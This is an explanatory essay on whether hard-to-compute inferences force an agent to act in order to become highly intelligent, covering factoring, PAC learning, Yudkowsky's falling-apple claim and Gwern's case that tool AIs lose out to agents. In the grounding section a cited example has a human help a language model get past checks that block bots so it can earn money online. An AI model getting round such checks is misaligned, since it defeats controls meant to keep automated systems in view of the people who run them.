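# Computational hardness of inference and whether an agent must act to become highly intelligent

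## What it means for an inference to be hard to compute

An inference is hard to compute when the available data determine the answer but no known method can find it in a practical amount of time. Cryptographers depend on such inferences, because a cipher protects a message only as long as an eavesdropper who has all the relevant information still cannot use it to recover the message. In computational learning theory, the study of what machines can learn from examples and with what resources, these inferences mark limits on learning. They also bear on whether a system can become highly intelligent by absorbing records of the world or must act in the world and observe the results. One argument for acting is that some facts would take a passive learner too long to work out, however complete its records, while an agent can take an action that makes the computation easy.

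An agent here is a system that receives observations and may choose actions. Its environment is the process that produces the observations and responds to the actions. Interaction is any exchange in which the agent's choices affect what it observes next. An agent that watches for longer without affecting what it sees gets further observation but not interaction. Much of the dispute about whether an agent must act depends on this distinction.

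### A product on Monday, a prime on Tuesday

Suppose that on Monday an agent sees a 2,048-bit number (about 617 decimal digits) and knows that it is the product of two primes. On Tuesday the agent sees one of the primes.

An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power knows both factors on Monday, because every whole number above 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes. When it is shown one of the two primes on Tuesday, it learns at most which one somebody chose to show. A real agent cannot work out the factors on Monday, but once it sees one of them on Tuesday, it finds the other with a single division.

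The same steps can be done by hand with 10,403. An agent can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on until it reaches the twenty-sixth prime, 101, which divides exactly and leaves 103. An agent that already has 101 needs one division instead of twenty-six. The saving is trivial here but grows enormously with the length of the number. For a 2,048-bit product, there are about 10³⁰⁵ primes to try.

Something similar happened in September 2026 with RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) product of two primes that RSA Security had published in 1991 as part of a public challenge. For decades anyone could read the number, but nobody published its factors. Then Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit prime on X. Anyone could now check that it was a factor and find the other one with a single division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or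 the new normal?* explained. Lu's technical account, summarised in Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, describes using the general number field sieve, the best method known for large numbers. His run took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, at an estimated cost of $414,000. Scientific American supposed that he had tried primes at random, but there are around 10¹²⁷ primes of that length, far too many for that to work.

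### Four ways for the prime to arrive

The prime can reach the agent by several routes, which differ in how much the agent controls.

| Kind of access | What the agent controls | How the prime might arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Only its own computing; it has Monday's number and nothing more | It does not arrive |
| Further observation | Only its own computing, but new data keep coming | Somebody publishes the prime |
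| Free choice of questions | Which question to put next, with no lasting consequences | The agent asks someone who knows the factors |
| Action in an environment that cannot be reset | What to do next, from whatever situation its earlier actions have produced | The agent opens a box that holds the prime |

Whether the agent waits, asks or opens the box, it ends up with the same prime and does the same division. A bystander who reads the slip over the agent's shoulder gains just as much. The example therefore shows that new data can make a hard computation easy, but it gives no reason yet to think the agent had to act to get the data.

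Watching can help even when nobody discloses a factor. Suppose that on Tuesday the observer sees a second product, 10,807, which shares a prime with 10,403. Euclid's method finds the largest common divisor of two numbers by taking remainders. Dividing 10,807 by 10,403 leaves 404; dividing 10,403 by 404 leaves 303; dividing 404 by 303 leaves 101; and 101 divides 303 exactly. So 101 is a factor of both products. The method stays fast for numbers thousands of bits long, so an observer can quickly factor two products that would each be infeasible to factor alone, if they have a prime in common.

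The agent could ask whether the smaller factor exceeds 64, then, if so, whether it exceeds 96, and so on, halving the range each time. Seven yes-or-no answers identify any factor below 128, and about 1,024 are enough for the 2,048-bit product. Choosing the questions again adds little, because a passive listener would learn just as much from a broadcast of the smaller prime, one binary digit at a time.

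When actions have lasting effects, opening a box is different from asking a question. Suppose the prime is in one of two boxes, and opening either one destroys whatever is in the other. An agent that could start again would try both. An agent that can't start again gets one attempt, and if it opens the empty box, it loses a prime it might have obtained by waiting.

The choice of question does seem to matter in some cases. One is RSA, the encryption and signature scheme that the challenge numbers are named after. In the simplest version of the scheme, the owner of a key knows the two primes and can sign any number. The signature is a second number. Anyone who raises it to a public power, and takes the remainder after dividing by the product of the primes, gets the signed number back. With 10,403 as the product and 7 as the public power, 2 is a valid signature on 128, because 2⁷ = 128. Anyone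 can make pairs like this by picking the signature first and then computing the number it signs. An agent that watches a stream of signatures on random numbers therefore receives only what it could have produced alone.

Signatures on numbers the agent chooses are more useful. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes an attack by researchers at UC San Diego and Inria Nancy that sends billions of queries to the key's owner and then needs about 2⁹⁰ operations against a 2,048-bit key, down from 2¹¹². For a 1,024-bit key, it needs 2⁶⁵, down from 2⁸⁰. The team carried out the 1,024-bit attack in about 1,380 years of single-core computing, while factoring such a key would take an estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000, according to Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). The attack forges signatures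 without finding the primes. The work has not yet been peer reviewed, and it compares one known attack with another, so it doesn't prove that no method without queries could do as well.

### Polynomial time and one-way functions

Computer scientists measure difficulty by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. For factoring, the size *n* is the length of the number in bits. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, times a constant. Long multiplication takes about *n*² steps, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Trial division can take about 2 to the power *n*/2 steps, so every two extra bits double the work. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, and intractable if no known or assumed method does.

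The running time of the number field sieve grows more slowly than that of trial division but much faster than any polynomial. RSA-250, with 829 bits, took 2,700 core-years in 2020, according to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*. Thomé, a researcher at INRIA who worked on that record, told Scientific American that he would expect RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation. RSA-260 is 33 bits longer, a difference that makes long multiplication take only about 8 per cent longer. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimated that a 2,048-bit key would take roughly ten billion times the effort of RSA-260, while multiplication at that length takes less than six times as long. On Lu's figures, one graphics processor would need over a hundred billion years to factor a 2,048-bit key. Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, has since factored an 896-bit key, slightly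 longer than RSA-260, with help from the company's model Claude, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic’s Claude-Found Cryptography Breakthrough Won’t Affect RSA, Says Nadim Kobeissi*, but a 2,048-bit key remains far harder to factor.

A polynomial-time method can still be too slow to use. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the example of a factoring method that takes *n*¹⁰ steps. For a 2,048-bit number, that is about 1.3 × 10³³ operations, which would take some 41 million years on a machine that performs a billion billion of them per second. Calling factoring intractable is a claim about methods that must handle any member of a family of numbers of growing length. A single number such as RSA-260 is not intractable in this sense, because its factors are now public and a program can simply print them.

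A fact is computationally locked if the data determine it but nobody can compute it from them in feasible time. "Computationally locked" is not an established term.

Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate for a one-way function, meaning a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Some outputs can be easy to invert, just as many whole numbers are easy to factor. Half of them are divisible by 2, and writing a number as a difference of two squares quickly factors a product of two primes that are very close together. For example, 10,403 equals 102² − 1², which is (102 − 1) × (102 + 1). The conjecture that factoring is hard therefore covers products of large primes picked at random. The number field sieve also uses squares. It searches for two whose difference is a multiple of the number being factored, and Lu's run gathered about 13.85 billion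 numerical relations to construct them.

### Learning a rule from labelled examples

Unlike factoring, which concerns one hidden fact, most theorems about learning concern a hidden rule, and they use separate measures for the number of examples and the computing time a learner needs. The usual framework is PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes a version in which a learner receives random examples from an unknown source, each with its correct label, and knows only that the labelling rule belongs to a certain class. The learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a rule that mislabels at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same source.

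Rules that join conditions with AND can be learned from few examples and in little time. For strings of four bits, the learner begins with all eight possible conditions ("the first bit is 1", "the first bit is 0", and so on) and removes every condition that a positive example violates. If 1100 is labeled "yes", the learner removes "the first bit is 0", "the second bit is 0", "the third bit is 1" and "the fourth bit is 1". After enough examples, the learner's answer is the remaining conditions joined with AND.

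The number of examples that a learner needs, whatever its computing time, is the sample complexity. For a class of |H| rules, any rule in the class that fits all of

m = (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

random examples is good enough. The count depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, so it stays small even for enormous classes. A learner with unlimited computing can use the formula directly, by testing every rule against the data until one fits. A real learner needs a shortcut, and as Servedio stresses, finding a rule that fits is often a computationally hard problem.

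Parity rules illustrate the gap. A parity rule has a hidden set of positions, and the label is 1 when an odd number of the bits at those positions are 1. Strings of 100 bits allow 2¹⁰⁰ such rules, about 10³⁰. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the formula gives only about 7,400 examples, but testing the rules one by one would take far too long. Parity rules can be found faster because each example is a linear equation. Suppose the strings have three bits and the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for positions in the hidden set and 0 for the others, and count 1 + 1 as 0. The first and last examples give s₁ + s₂ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0, so s₃ = 1. The second example gives s₂ + s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. The hidden set is therefore positions 1 and 3. The same elimination method runs in polynomial time and can handle strings of thousands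 of bits.

The problem is called parity with noise when some of the labels are wrong. For example, if the label of 011 flips to 0, the same algebra yields positions 2 and 3, with no sign of an error. When the share of flipped labels is fixed and below one half, a reasoner who can score all 2ⁿ candidates can still identify the hidden set from a number of examples proportional to the number of bits. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that finds the set from random examples, and cryptographers build systems on the conjecture that there is none. If the conjecture is true, the hidden set is computationally locked.

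DNF formulas are another class that has long been hard to learn efficiently. A DNF formula is an OR of several ANDs, such as "(bit 1 and bit 2) or (bit 3 and not bit 4)". Servedio notes that Valiant's 1984 method takes time that grows roughly like *n* to the power *k* for formulas with *k* ANDs, and that no one has improved on it in four decades for constant *k*. This time is polynomial when *k* is fixed, but it grows rapidly as *k* increases.

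Besides receiving examples, some learners can make membership queries, in which they choose an input and get its correct label. Membership queries formalize the freedom to choose one's own questions. For a noiseless parity rule on three bits, the queries 100, 010 and 001 show which positions belong to the hidden set. For the DNF formula above, a learner that knows 1100 is positive can query 0100, receive the label 0, and conclude that bit 1 matters for that input. A computational separation is a proof, usually under an assumption from cryptography, that a problem is tractable with one kind of access to data and intractable with another. Several separations concern finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states that change state as they read a string and then accept or reject it. For example, a two-state automaton that switches state at every 1 can accept exactly the strings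 with an odd number of 1s.

### What the hardness results assume

Nobody has proved that factoring is intractable, that parity with noise is hard, or that any one-way function exists. Hardness results for learning depend on unproven assumptions, and Servedio distinguishes two kinds of result by the strength of the assumption they need. Some results show only that a learner cannot efficiently find a rule in a prescribed form. These rest on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no polynomial-time method. Other results show that no efficient learner can predict the labels at all, whatever form its rule takes. These need a stronger assumption, common in cryptography, that a problem is hard on average and not just in its worst instances. Hardness also depends on the type of computer. Peter Shor proved in 1994 that a quantum computer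 could factor in polynomial time.

Several assumptions of this kind were challenged in the autumn of 2026. On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, were helping to organise an independent review, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret*. OpenAI's claimed algorithm is faster than exponential but not polynomial, so it would leave open whether P equals NP, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* points out. A month later Google released a paper by its AI system Cogentic with a better guaranteed running time for factoring. If the proof holds, the guaranteed time grows at the rate mathematicians already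 expected of the number field sieve, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), and the result breaks nothing in practice.

The result closest to learning theory, which came from Anthropic on 30 November, is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). These problems include some versions of learning with errors, which resembles parity with noise but uses larger numbers in place of bits. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, judges that at the sizes now in use the algorithm needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks. It also relays Anthropic's statement that it had found no improvement for ordinary computers. None of this makes Monday's number feasible to compute, but it does mean that any claim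 that a fact is locked is provisional, since a better algorithm could unlock the fact without new data.

### Absent, rare or locked

An agent may fail to learn something from its data for quite different reasons, and acting can remedy the failure in every case.

An inference may be impossible because the data do not contain the fact in question. Suppose that two lamps are each on half the time and match 90 per cent of the time. The left lamp may drive the right one, or the right may drive the left. Both causal structures predict the same record: both lamps on 45 per cent of the time, both off 45 per cent, and each mismatch 5 per cent. Neither unlimited computing nor a thousand more years of the same record would show which structure is correct. An agent that switches the left lamp by hand finds out quickly, because the right lamp matches it nine times out of ten if the left drives the right,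 and is unaffected if the right drives the left.

Sometimes the fact can appear in the data, but so rarely that an observer is unlikely to see it. Suppose one keypad code in a million opens a door, and an observer watches strangers enter codes at random. After 1,000 attempts, the observer has about a one in a thousand chance of having seen the door open. More observations would solve this, and so would acting, if the agent knew where to look. The PAC framework accounts for rarity through ε, which lets a learner be wrong about inputs that hardly ever occur.

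The fact may instead be locked, as the factors are on Monday, meaning that the agent's data determine it but computing it is too hard. More data of the same kind may not help. A million more products of unrelated primes, for example, would not help the agent factor the one it has. A better algorithm would help, as would an observation that makes the computation easy.

Only locked facts bear on the claim that computational limits force an agent to act. One check is to imagine giving the passive learner's data to a reasoner with unlimited computing power. If that reasoner still couldn't tell which lamp drives the other, or which code opens the door, then the passive learner lacked data, and faster computing would not have helped. Experiments in which active learners beat passive ones often don't show whether computation was the reason, because an agent that moves around and tries things usually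 collects missing facts, rare facts and computational shortcuts all at once. Anyone who attributes the advantage to easier computation has to rule out absence and rarity first, and then show that the same observations would have helped less if the learner had merely received them.

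## Arguments and thought experiments about learning without acting

The claim that hard computations force an agent to act rests on five premises:

1. The data an agent already has determine some fact.
2. Computing that fact from those data is beyond the agent's means.
3. Later data would make the computation cheap.
4. Those later data come only through the agent's own actions.
5. An agent needs facts of this kind to become highly intelligent.

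If all five are true, an agent that never acts cannot become highly intelligent. The first three are true of Monday's product and Tuesday's prime, but on their own they show only that more time or more data can help.

The fourth premise, which brings in acting, is a strong claim because it rules out relying on other people's actions as well as waiting. Henry Cavendish had to build and use an apparatus to measure the gravitational pull between metal balls in the 1790s, but anyone can now read his result. A system that learns from books gets the results of a great many experiments this way. If a fact can be discovered only by experiment, somebody must act, but it doesn't follow that every intelligent agent must.

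The fifth premise has to concern the same facts as the other four. Prime factors fit the first three premises well, but nobody needs the factors of a 2,048-bit number to be intelligent. Physics and engineering fit the fifth much better, but anyone who uses them as examples has to show that their facts are locked, not just missing from the data. The best-known dispute about learning by watching is about physics, and much of that dispute is about whether the data determine the answer at all.

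### Three frames of a falling apple

In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message*, a short story about how much a mind could learn from very little data. It takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, timed so that one star's change reaches Earth each second. People record the changes as bits. At the 16,385th bit the pattern starts to repeat approximately, which suggests a grid with 512 cells in each row and 32 bits in each cell. The changes stop after about six weeks and 4,194,304 bits.

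Nobody on Earth can reply or ask for more. After years of analysis, two main theories remain. The first is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. The second is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, but running it on the largest computers produces nothing meaningful. Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits, enough for four of its 131,072 cells, fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. By the fifth grid, people have worked out a physics that predicts nearly everything they see.

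The characters settle the dispute by watching for longer. Much later in the story, they do act. They also read the aliens' physics papers and learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had.

Yudkowsky claims that a Bayesian superintelligence (one that gives every hypothesis a probability and revises it as data arrive) could watch a falling apple through a webcam and be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. He adds that it might guess general relativity from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

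Measuring an acceleration takes at least three frames, because two give only a speed. An apple that starts from rest, filmed at 30 frames a second, has fallen about 5.4 mm by the second frame and 21.8 mm by the third. It therefore falls 16.3 mm in the second interval, 10.9 mm more than in the first, and this difference gives the acceleration. Three frames are not enough to check whether the acceleration stays constant.

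In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that many theories fit such frames. The ground might push or pull everything with a constant force, the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or objects might accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation looks more extravagant, because it requires an object outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it.

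If two theories predict the frames equally well, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If general relativity starts out a million times less probable than a constant downward force, it is still a million times less probable after three frames. Whether that counts as "under consideration" depends on how many hypotheses the machine keeps.

This is partly why the two writers end up arguing about different claims. Titotal takes the claim to be that the machine would rank Newtonian gravity near the top after three frames, and would give general relativity a decently high likelihood after one frame each of an apple and some grass. The objections to that claim are convincing. They are much less convincing against the weaker claim that the machine would merely think of the theory, and Yudkowsky did say that general relativity might not be the dominant hypothesis. But merely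 thinking of a theory doesn't help an agent much if it has to choose between that theory and a million others.

A second apple in the picture wouldn't help. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each of them roughly a nanometre in ten seconds. (Titotal gives about a tenth of that distance because of a tenfold error in converting the force to an acceleration.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Cavendish could detect an attraction between objects in a room only because he used a 160 kg ball, a torsion balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind, and titotal notes that nobody runs such an experiment by accident.

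The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came mostly from watching rather than acting. Astronomers had measured a drift in Mercury's orbit, about a hundredth of a degree per century, that Newton's theory could not account for, and in 1919 others photographed starlight bending around the Sun during an eclipse. They had to build telescopes and travel to the eclipse, but they didn't manipulate what they observed, and a passive learner with their photographic plates would have had the same evidence. Acting also doesn't always settle the matter. According to general relativity, no experiment inside a small closed cabin can distinguish steady acceleration from gravity, so an agent that suspected it was on a spaceship would have to look outside to find out.

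The apple is a poor example for the five premises because the frames don't determine the law of gravity. The first premise therefore fails, and unlimited computing power would not help the observer. Titotal illustrates this by showing readers a picture of an apple and one of grass and asking how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from them. Titotal later reveals that both pictures are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

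### What the data determine and what a machine can reach

Yudkowsky's optimism comes from an ideal called Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates them all on the data. The only limit on such a reasoner is information. According to *That Alien Message*, one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones, and a single uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds over seven million bits. Many of those bits are redundant, however, as they would be in Titotal's example of a 400-megapixel photograph taken in the dark with the lens cap on.

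Solomonoff induction also requires infinite computing power. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, and says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no mind will ever come close to using its sensory data efficiently. So he doesn't claim that an observer with a real computer could match the ideal reasoner.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Amazon and Google Brain, addresses this gap. The author agrees with titotal about the apple but supposes, for the sake of argument, that three frames do contain enough information to discover gravity. Even then, the author argues, no superintelligence would discover it. The post calls everything that follows from a set of data the "maximum inference" and argues that a system can work out much less than that.

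The author gives an example of each kind of failure. In one, someone has three siblings, the first male and the second female. No amount of intelligence can reveal the sex of the third, because the information isn't there. In the other, a map determines the shortest route that visits every city on a list (the travelling salesman problem), but finding that route can take a great deal of computation. For a couple of hundred cities, the author writes, it would take more computation than the fastest computers could do in the lifetime of the universe.

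The essayist Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that people have found exact shortest routes for travelling salesman problems with as many as 85,900 cities, even though just 200 cities allow about 2 × 10³⁷² round trips, far too many to check one by one. Their programs prove that whole groups of routes must be longer than one already found and discard each group at once. The problem is still intractable in the worst case, as far as anyone knows, but the example shows how easily an argument from hardness can confuse the slowness of one method with the difficulty of the task.

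*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* doesn't rest its case on such problems, and it says that hard problems in computer science don't prove that learning has practical limits. Nobody has stated "discover gravity" precisely enough to measure its difficulty, and a footnote allows that it might turn out to be easy given the right data. The paper argues instead that inferences have to come in order. For example, someone who can't multiply can't yet learn to raise numbers to powers. A system can draw only the conclusions that its existing concepts allow, so a system that starts with nothing has to go through many steps, however clever it is. It can skip steps only if it starts with the knowledge they would have produced, and that knowledge also had to come from somewhere.

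This is plausible, but the number of steps could be large or small. One reader of *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* accepted that learning speed has limits but suspected that they lie far above human performance. The reader compared learning to multiplication, which also has limits, though a ZX81, a cheap home computer from 1981, would beat all of humanity at it. Another reader suggested that a superintelligence could consider millions of hypotheses at once, while a human scientist considers one or a few. The author replied that generating the hypotheses also takes processing.

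If the author is right, learning takes a lot of data and computing. That supports the second premise but has no bearing on the fourth, and the author drew nearly the opposite conclusion about acting. In the 2023 post, the author argued that systems that learned by trial and error from scratch had failed to generalise because they lacked the reusable concepts that a model gets from a huge body of text. On this view, the first steps are easier for a learner that reads, and trial and error becomes useful later.

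### When the problem comes before its answer

Text can contain a hard problem and its answer side by side. Yudkowsky gives an example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), an essay about language models that learn by predicting the next word of internet text. He supposes that somewhere online there is a list in which each line gives a product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second.

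A person can write the line "10403, 101, 103" by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right reads the product first, so it has to factor 10,403 to predict the rest. If the same numbers were in the order "101, 103, 10403", it would only have to multiply. With large primes, factoring is infeasible but multiplying is still easy. Yudkowsky gives a second example with hashes, which are short codes that are easy to compute from a text but infeasible to reverse. Predicting a text from its hash requires breaking the hash function, but writing a hash followed by its text takes no special ability.

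He wanted to rebut the idea that a system trained on human writing cannot become more capable than the writers. The example is also useful for the question of acting, because the reader gets the answer without doing anything. Predicting the first prime is infeasible, but it appears on the page one step later and makes the second easy to predict. The example satisfies the first three premises but not the fourth.

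The model learns little from the primes, though, since any system that can multiply could have written such lines itself. It can learn more from Yudkowsky's other examples, such as the results section of a scientific paper, which follows the description of the experiment. A system that reads enough of these sees many questions followed by answers that other people did the experiments to find.

Several readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* doubted that a real model would attempt the hard predictions. One argued that a system with limited resources would not spend much effort on a string that looks like a list of random numbers, particularly if reversing the process that made it looked likely to take a lot of computation. Another, discussing the hash example, said that if each character of a hash is one of 64 equally likely symbols, a model can give each symbol a probability of 1/64.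 The model could instead guess a whole message, compute its hash and predict that, but the guess would almost always be wrong, so training would discourage this.

A model that is writing its own text, by contrast, can choose a message privately, compute its hash, print the hash and then reveal the message. Someone who makes a puzzle can start from the solution instead of having to find it. This is an advantage of producing text over predicting it, but a machine doesn't need an environment for this, because it can make up puzzles in its own memory.

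Yudkowsky also writes that GPT-4 has perhaps 200 steps of computation in which to predict each word, although the person who wrote the passage may have worked on it for hours. Some of what such a model can't predict would therefore become predictable if the model could think for longer.

### Knowing the rules and practising alone

Some writers on AI risk reject the fourth premise more generally. They argue that an agent never strictly needs trial and error once it knows how its environment works. On their account, a rule of thumb is a claim that some action tends to achieve a certain goal in a certain environment. Since the environment and the goal together determine which actions succeed, an agent that knows both gets no further information from trying things out.

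Noughts and crosses is their favourite illustration. Someone who has just learned the rules can see that the centre is a good opening move without playing a game, because it lies on four of the eight winning lines, while each corner lies on three and each edge square on two.

The argument is sound as a claim about information, but it doesn't address the disputed question of how much computation inference takes. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine whether White can force a win, yet nobody knows whether White can. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 possible positions, few enough for a person to list, while Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰. If it were enough that the environment determines the right action, it would also be enough that a product determines its factors, and encryption that relies on factoring being hard would not work. Someone who knows the rules but lacks the computation to work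 out their consequences is in the position that the first two premises describe.

Defenders of the argument concede that experience is often the most efficient way to learn how an environment works, since the rules of the real world are seldom given in advance. But they say it isn't necessary in principle. Engineers build prototype rockets because prototypes cost less than the alternatives, but in principle they could learn the relevant physics from small experiments without rockets and then build one that works the first time. Somebody would still have to do those small experiments, however, and for an agent with limited resources, the most efficient way to learn may be the only feasible one.

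A better reply is that an agent that knows the rules can practise in simulation. One reader of *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from the rules alone, by playing against itself. The reader thought this was neither slow nor narrow. The author answered a similar point by saying that several million games of Go are a lot of processing. Both can be right, since the program needed a large amount of something like experience, but all of it took place inside a computer.

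Simulated practice is a kind of interaction, since the agent's choices affect what it sees next. But it cannot provide a missing fact, because everything in the simulation follows from what the agent put into it. An agent that doesn't know which of two lamps controls the other cannot find out by simulating them, since it would have to choose an answer to build the simulation. Practice can only turn computing time into skill. When it succeeds, it shows that the agent had enough computing power to work out the consequences of the rules and didn't need to observe them in the world.

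Simulation can also require too much computation even when the rules are known. A molecule of table salt has 28 electrons. To store its full quantum state on a grid with only ten points in each direction, a computer needs a number for every combination of positions, or 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A chemist with some salt can measure many of its properties in an afternoon. The law and the ingredients determine these properties, but computing them directly is infeasible, and an experiment makes the computation unnecessary. This example fits the first three premises better than the falling apple does.

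It still does not prove the fourth. Physicists have approximations that predict many properties of salt well without the full quantum state, and anybody can look up the measured values. The case for acting is stronger for a material that nobody has made, because it has no measured values to look up and an approximation may not be accurate enough.

### An agent can decline to act

Many people have hoped to make AI safe by building "tool AIs", which answer questions and leave all the acting to humans. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that such systems will be less intelligent than agents as well as less useful, and offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always act as a tool by choosing only to communicate, so it does as well as a tool where other actions don't help and can do better where they do.

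He attaches two conditions: the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time left to make up for what it loses by exploring. A small example shows why both matter. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 points per round by doing nothing, and an untested action will earn either 1 point every time or 0 points every time, with equal probability. With one round left, trying the action earns 0.5 points on average, which is worse than doing nothing. With two rounds left, the agent can try it once and go back to doing nothing if it fails, which earns 1.3 points on average, against 1.2 for never trying. With a hundred rounds left, the same strategy earns 79.7 points on average, against 60.

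Now suppose that the action, if it is the bad one, also ruins every later round. Trying it then earns an average of 0.5 points per round, however many rounds remain, so the cautious agent always does better. An agent that knew all this would match the tool by declining to act, but one that didn't might explore and do worse. The proof therefore compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and an agent that is still learning may not perform as well as either.

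The proof also doesn't show how much acting helps. Gwern acknowledges that someone could accept it and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent. His evidence for a real gap comes largely from statistics. Researchers who check a clinical trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed design would use. An experimenter who takes more measurements where the uncertainty is greatest can gain 50 per cent or more over one who divides them evenly. In queueing theory, customers who look at two random queues and join the shorter one have far shorter worst-case delays than customers who join one at random, and looking at three or more shortens the delays only a little further.

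These savings are worthwhile, but none of them makes an infeasible computation feasible. Many of Gwern's other examples don't involve an environment. He counts it as an action when a neural network concentrates on part of an image, or when a training program picks which stored examples to learn from next. A passive observer that controls its own computing could do both. These examples support the view that choosing is useful, which is broader than the view that a system must act on the world.

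One of his points, that an agent can change its surroundings to make a question easier, does depend on the world. A warehouse owner whose robots navigate poorly can paint lines or stick barcodes on the floor so that the robots can always tell where they are. Watching the unmarked floor for longer would not have this effect. But the markings would work just as well if somebody else added them, so this is at least as much an argument for living in a convenient world as for acting in it.

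In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts to the reward that follows. Gwern calls this a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but he thinks it is the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

### Whether intelligence needs locked facts

Most of the case against the fifth premise comes from Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which responds to the claim that hard problems will keep AI from ever getting far ahead of humans. Gwern argues that hardness results usually concern exact answers to the worst instances of a fully general problem, which real agents seldom need. Agents can accept a good approximation, rely on typical cases being easier, or sometimes solve a different problem instead. For example, by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length, so a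 delivery company would gain almost nothing from the exact answer.

For some problems, a nearly correct answer is useless. A learner that gets the hidden set of a parity rule right except for one position will predict the labels of random strings correctly only half the time, no better than guessing. An observer can do well without finding exact answers if the facts that matter for intelligence are like delivery routes, but not if many of them are like hidden parities. Nobody has shown which comparison fits science or engineering better, although the success of approximations in both suggests that problems like delivery routes are more common.

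Nearly correct answers are least useful in cryptography, but Gwern argues that even there the difficulty of factoring matters less than most other things that determine whether a real system is secure. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe how the US National Security Agency gets around encryption. It has intercepted computers in the post to install bugs, tapped cables between data centres, and obtained keys by legal order or by breaking in.

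Gwern argues that mathematical hardness rarely stops a capable adversary, and the examples support him. But they also show the agency acting. It could not compute the keys from the messages it had recorded, so it stole them. The examples illustrate the first four of the five premises very well, except that a leak would have served the agency just as well as a burglary. It is harder to argue that a system must steal keys to become intelligent.

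Others accept that interaction is necessary but deny that it has to be physical. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence by four abilities: having goals, predicting, understanding causes and learning from experience. Grounding means that a system's symbols have a consistent connection to things outside it. Embodiment means being present in physical space. They argue that all four abilities except prediction require grounding, and that none requires embodiment.

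Their example is a language model that works on the internet to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It can write files and programs, sell small pieces of software and see which products bring in the most. A cooperative human transfers money for it and gets it past checks that block bots, but contributes no ideas.

This model acts constantly, although it has no body. Ma and Narayanan define an agent as something that senses and acts in a continuous loop, and they hold that a system learns about causes by changing things and observing the results. As evidence, they cite language models that perform better once they can use tools. This shows that interaction is useful, but not that a system which only reads could never understand causes, particularly if it reads about experiments in which other people changed things. Some of the disagreement is also about how to define intelligence,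 since a system that never acts can hardly meet a definition that includes learning from its own experience.

They come closest to the argument from computational cost in an appendix on physical intuition, the everyday sense of how objects move and respond to handling. They write that a system could in principle acquire this intuition from images and sound, given enough data and computing. They concede that this would be extremely inefficient, and that having a body may be the only tractable way to acquire it. This concession nearly amounts to the second and fourth premises together, although they don't estimate how much computation either route would require. They respond by denying the fifth premise, arguing that a system in a digital environment can master that environment without physical intuition. They also cite AI systems that have learned about gravity from visual input alone, so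 a system can acquire at least part of physical intuition just by watching.

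## Proofs that asking questions can make a hard problem easy

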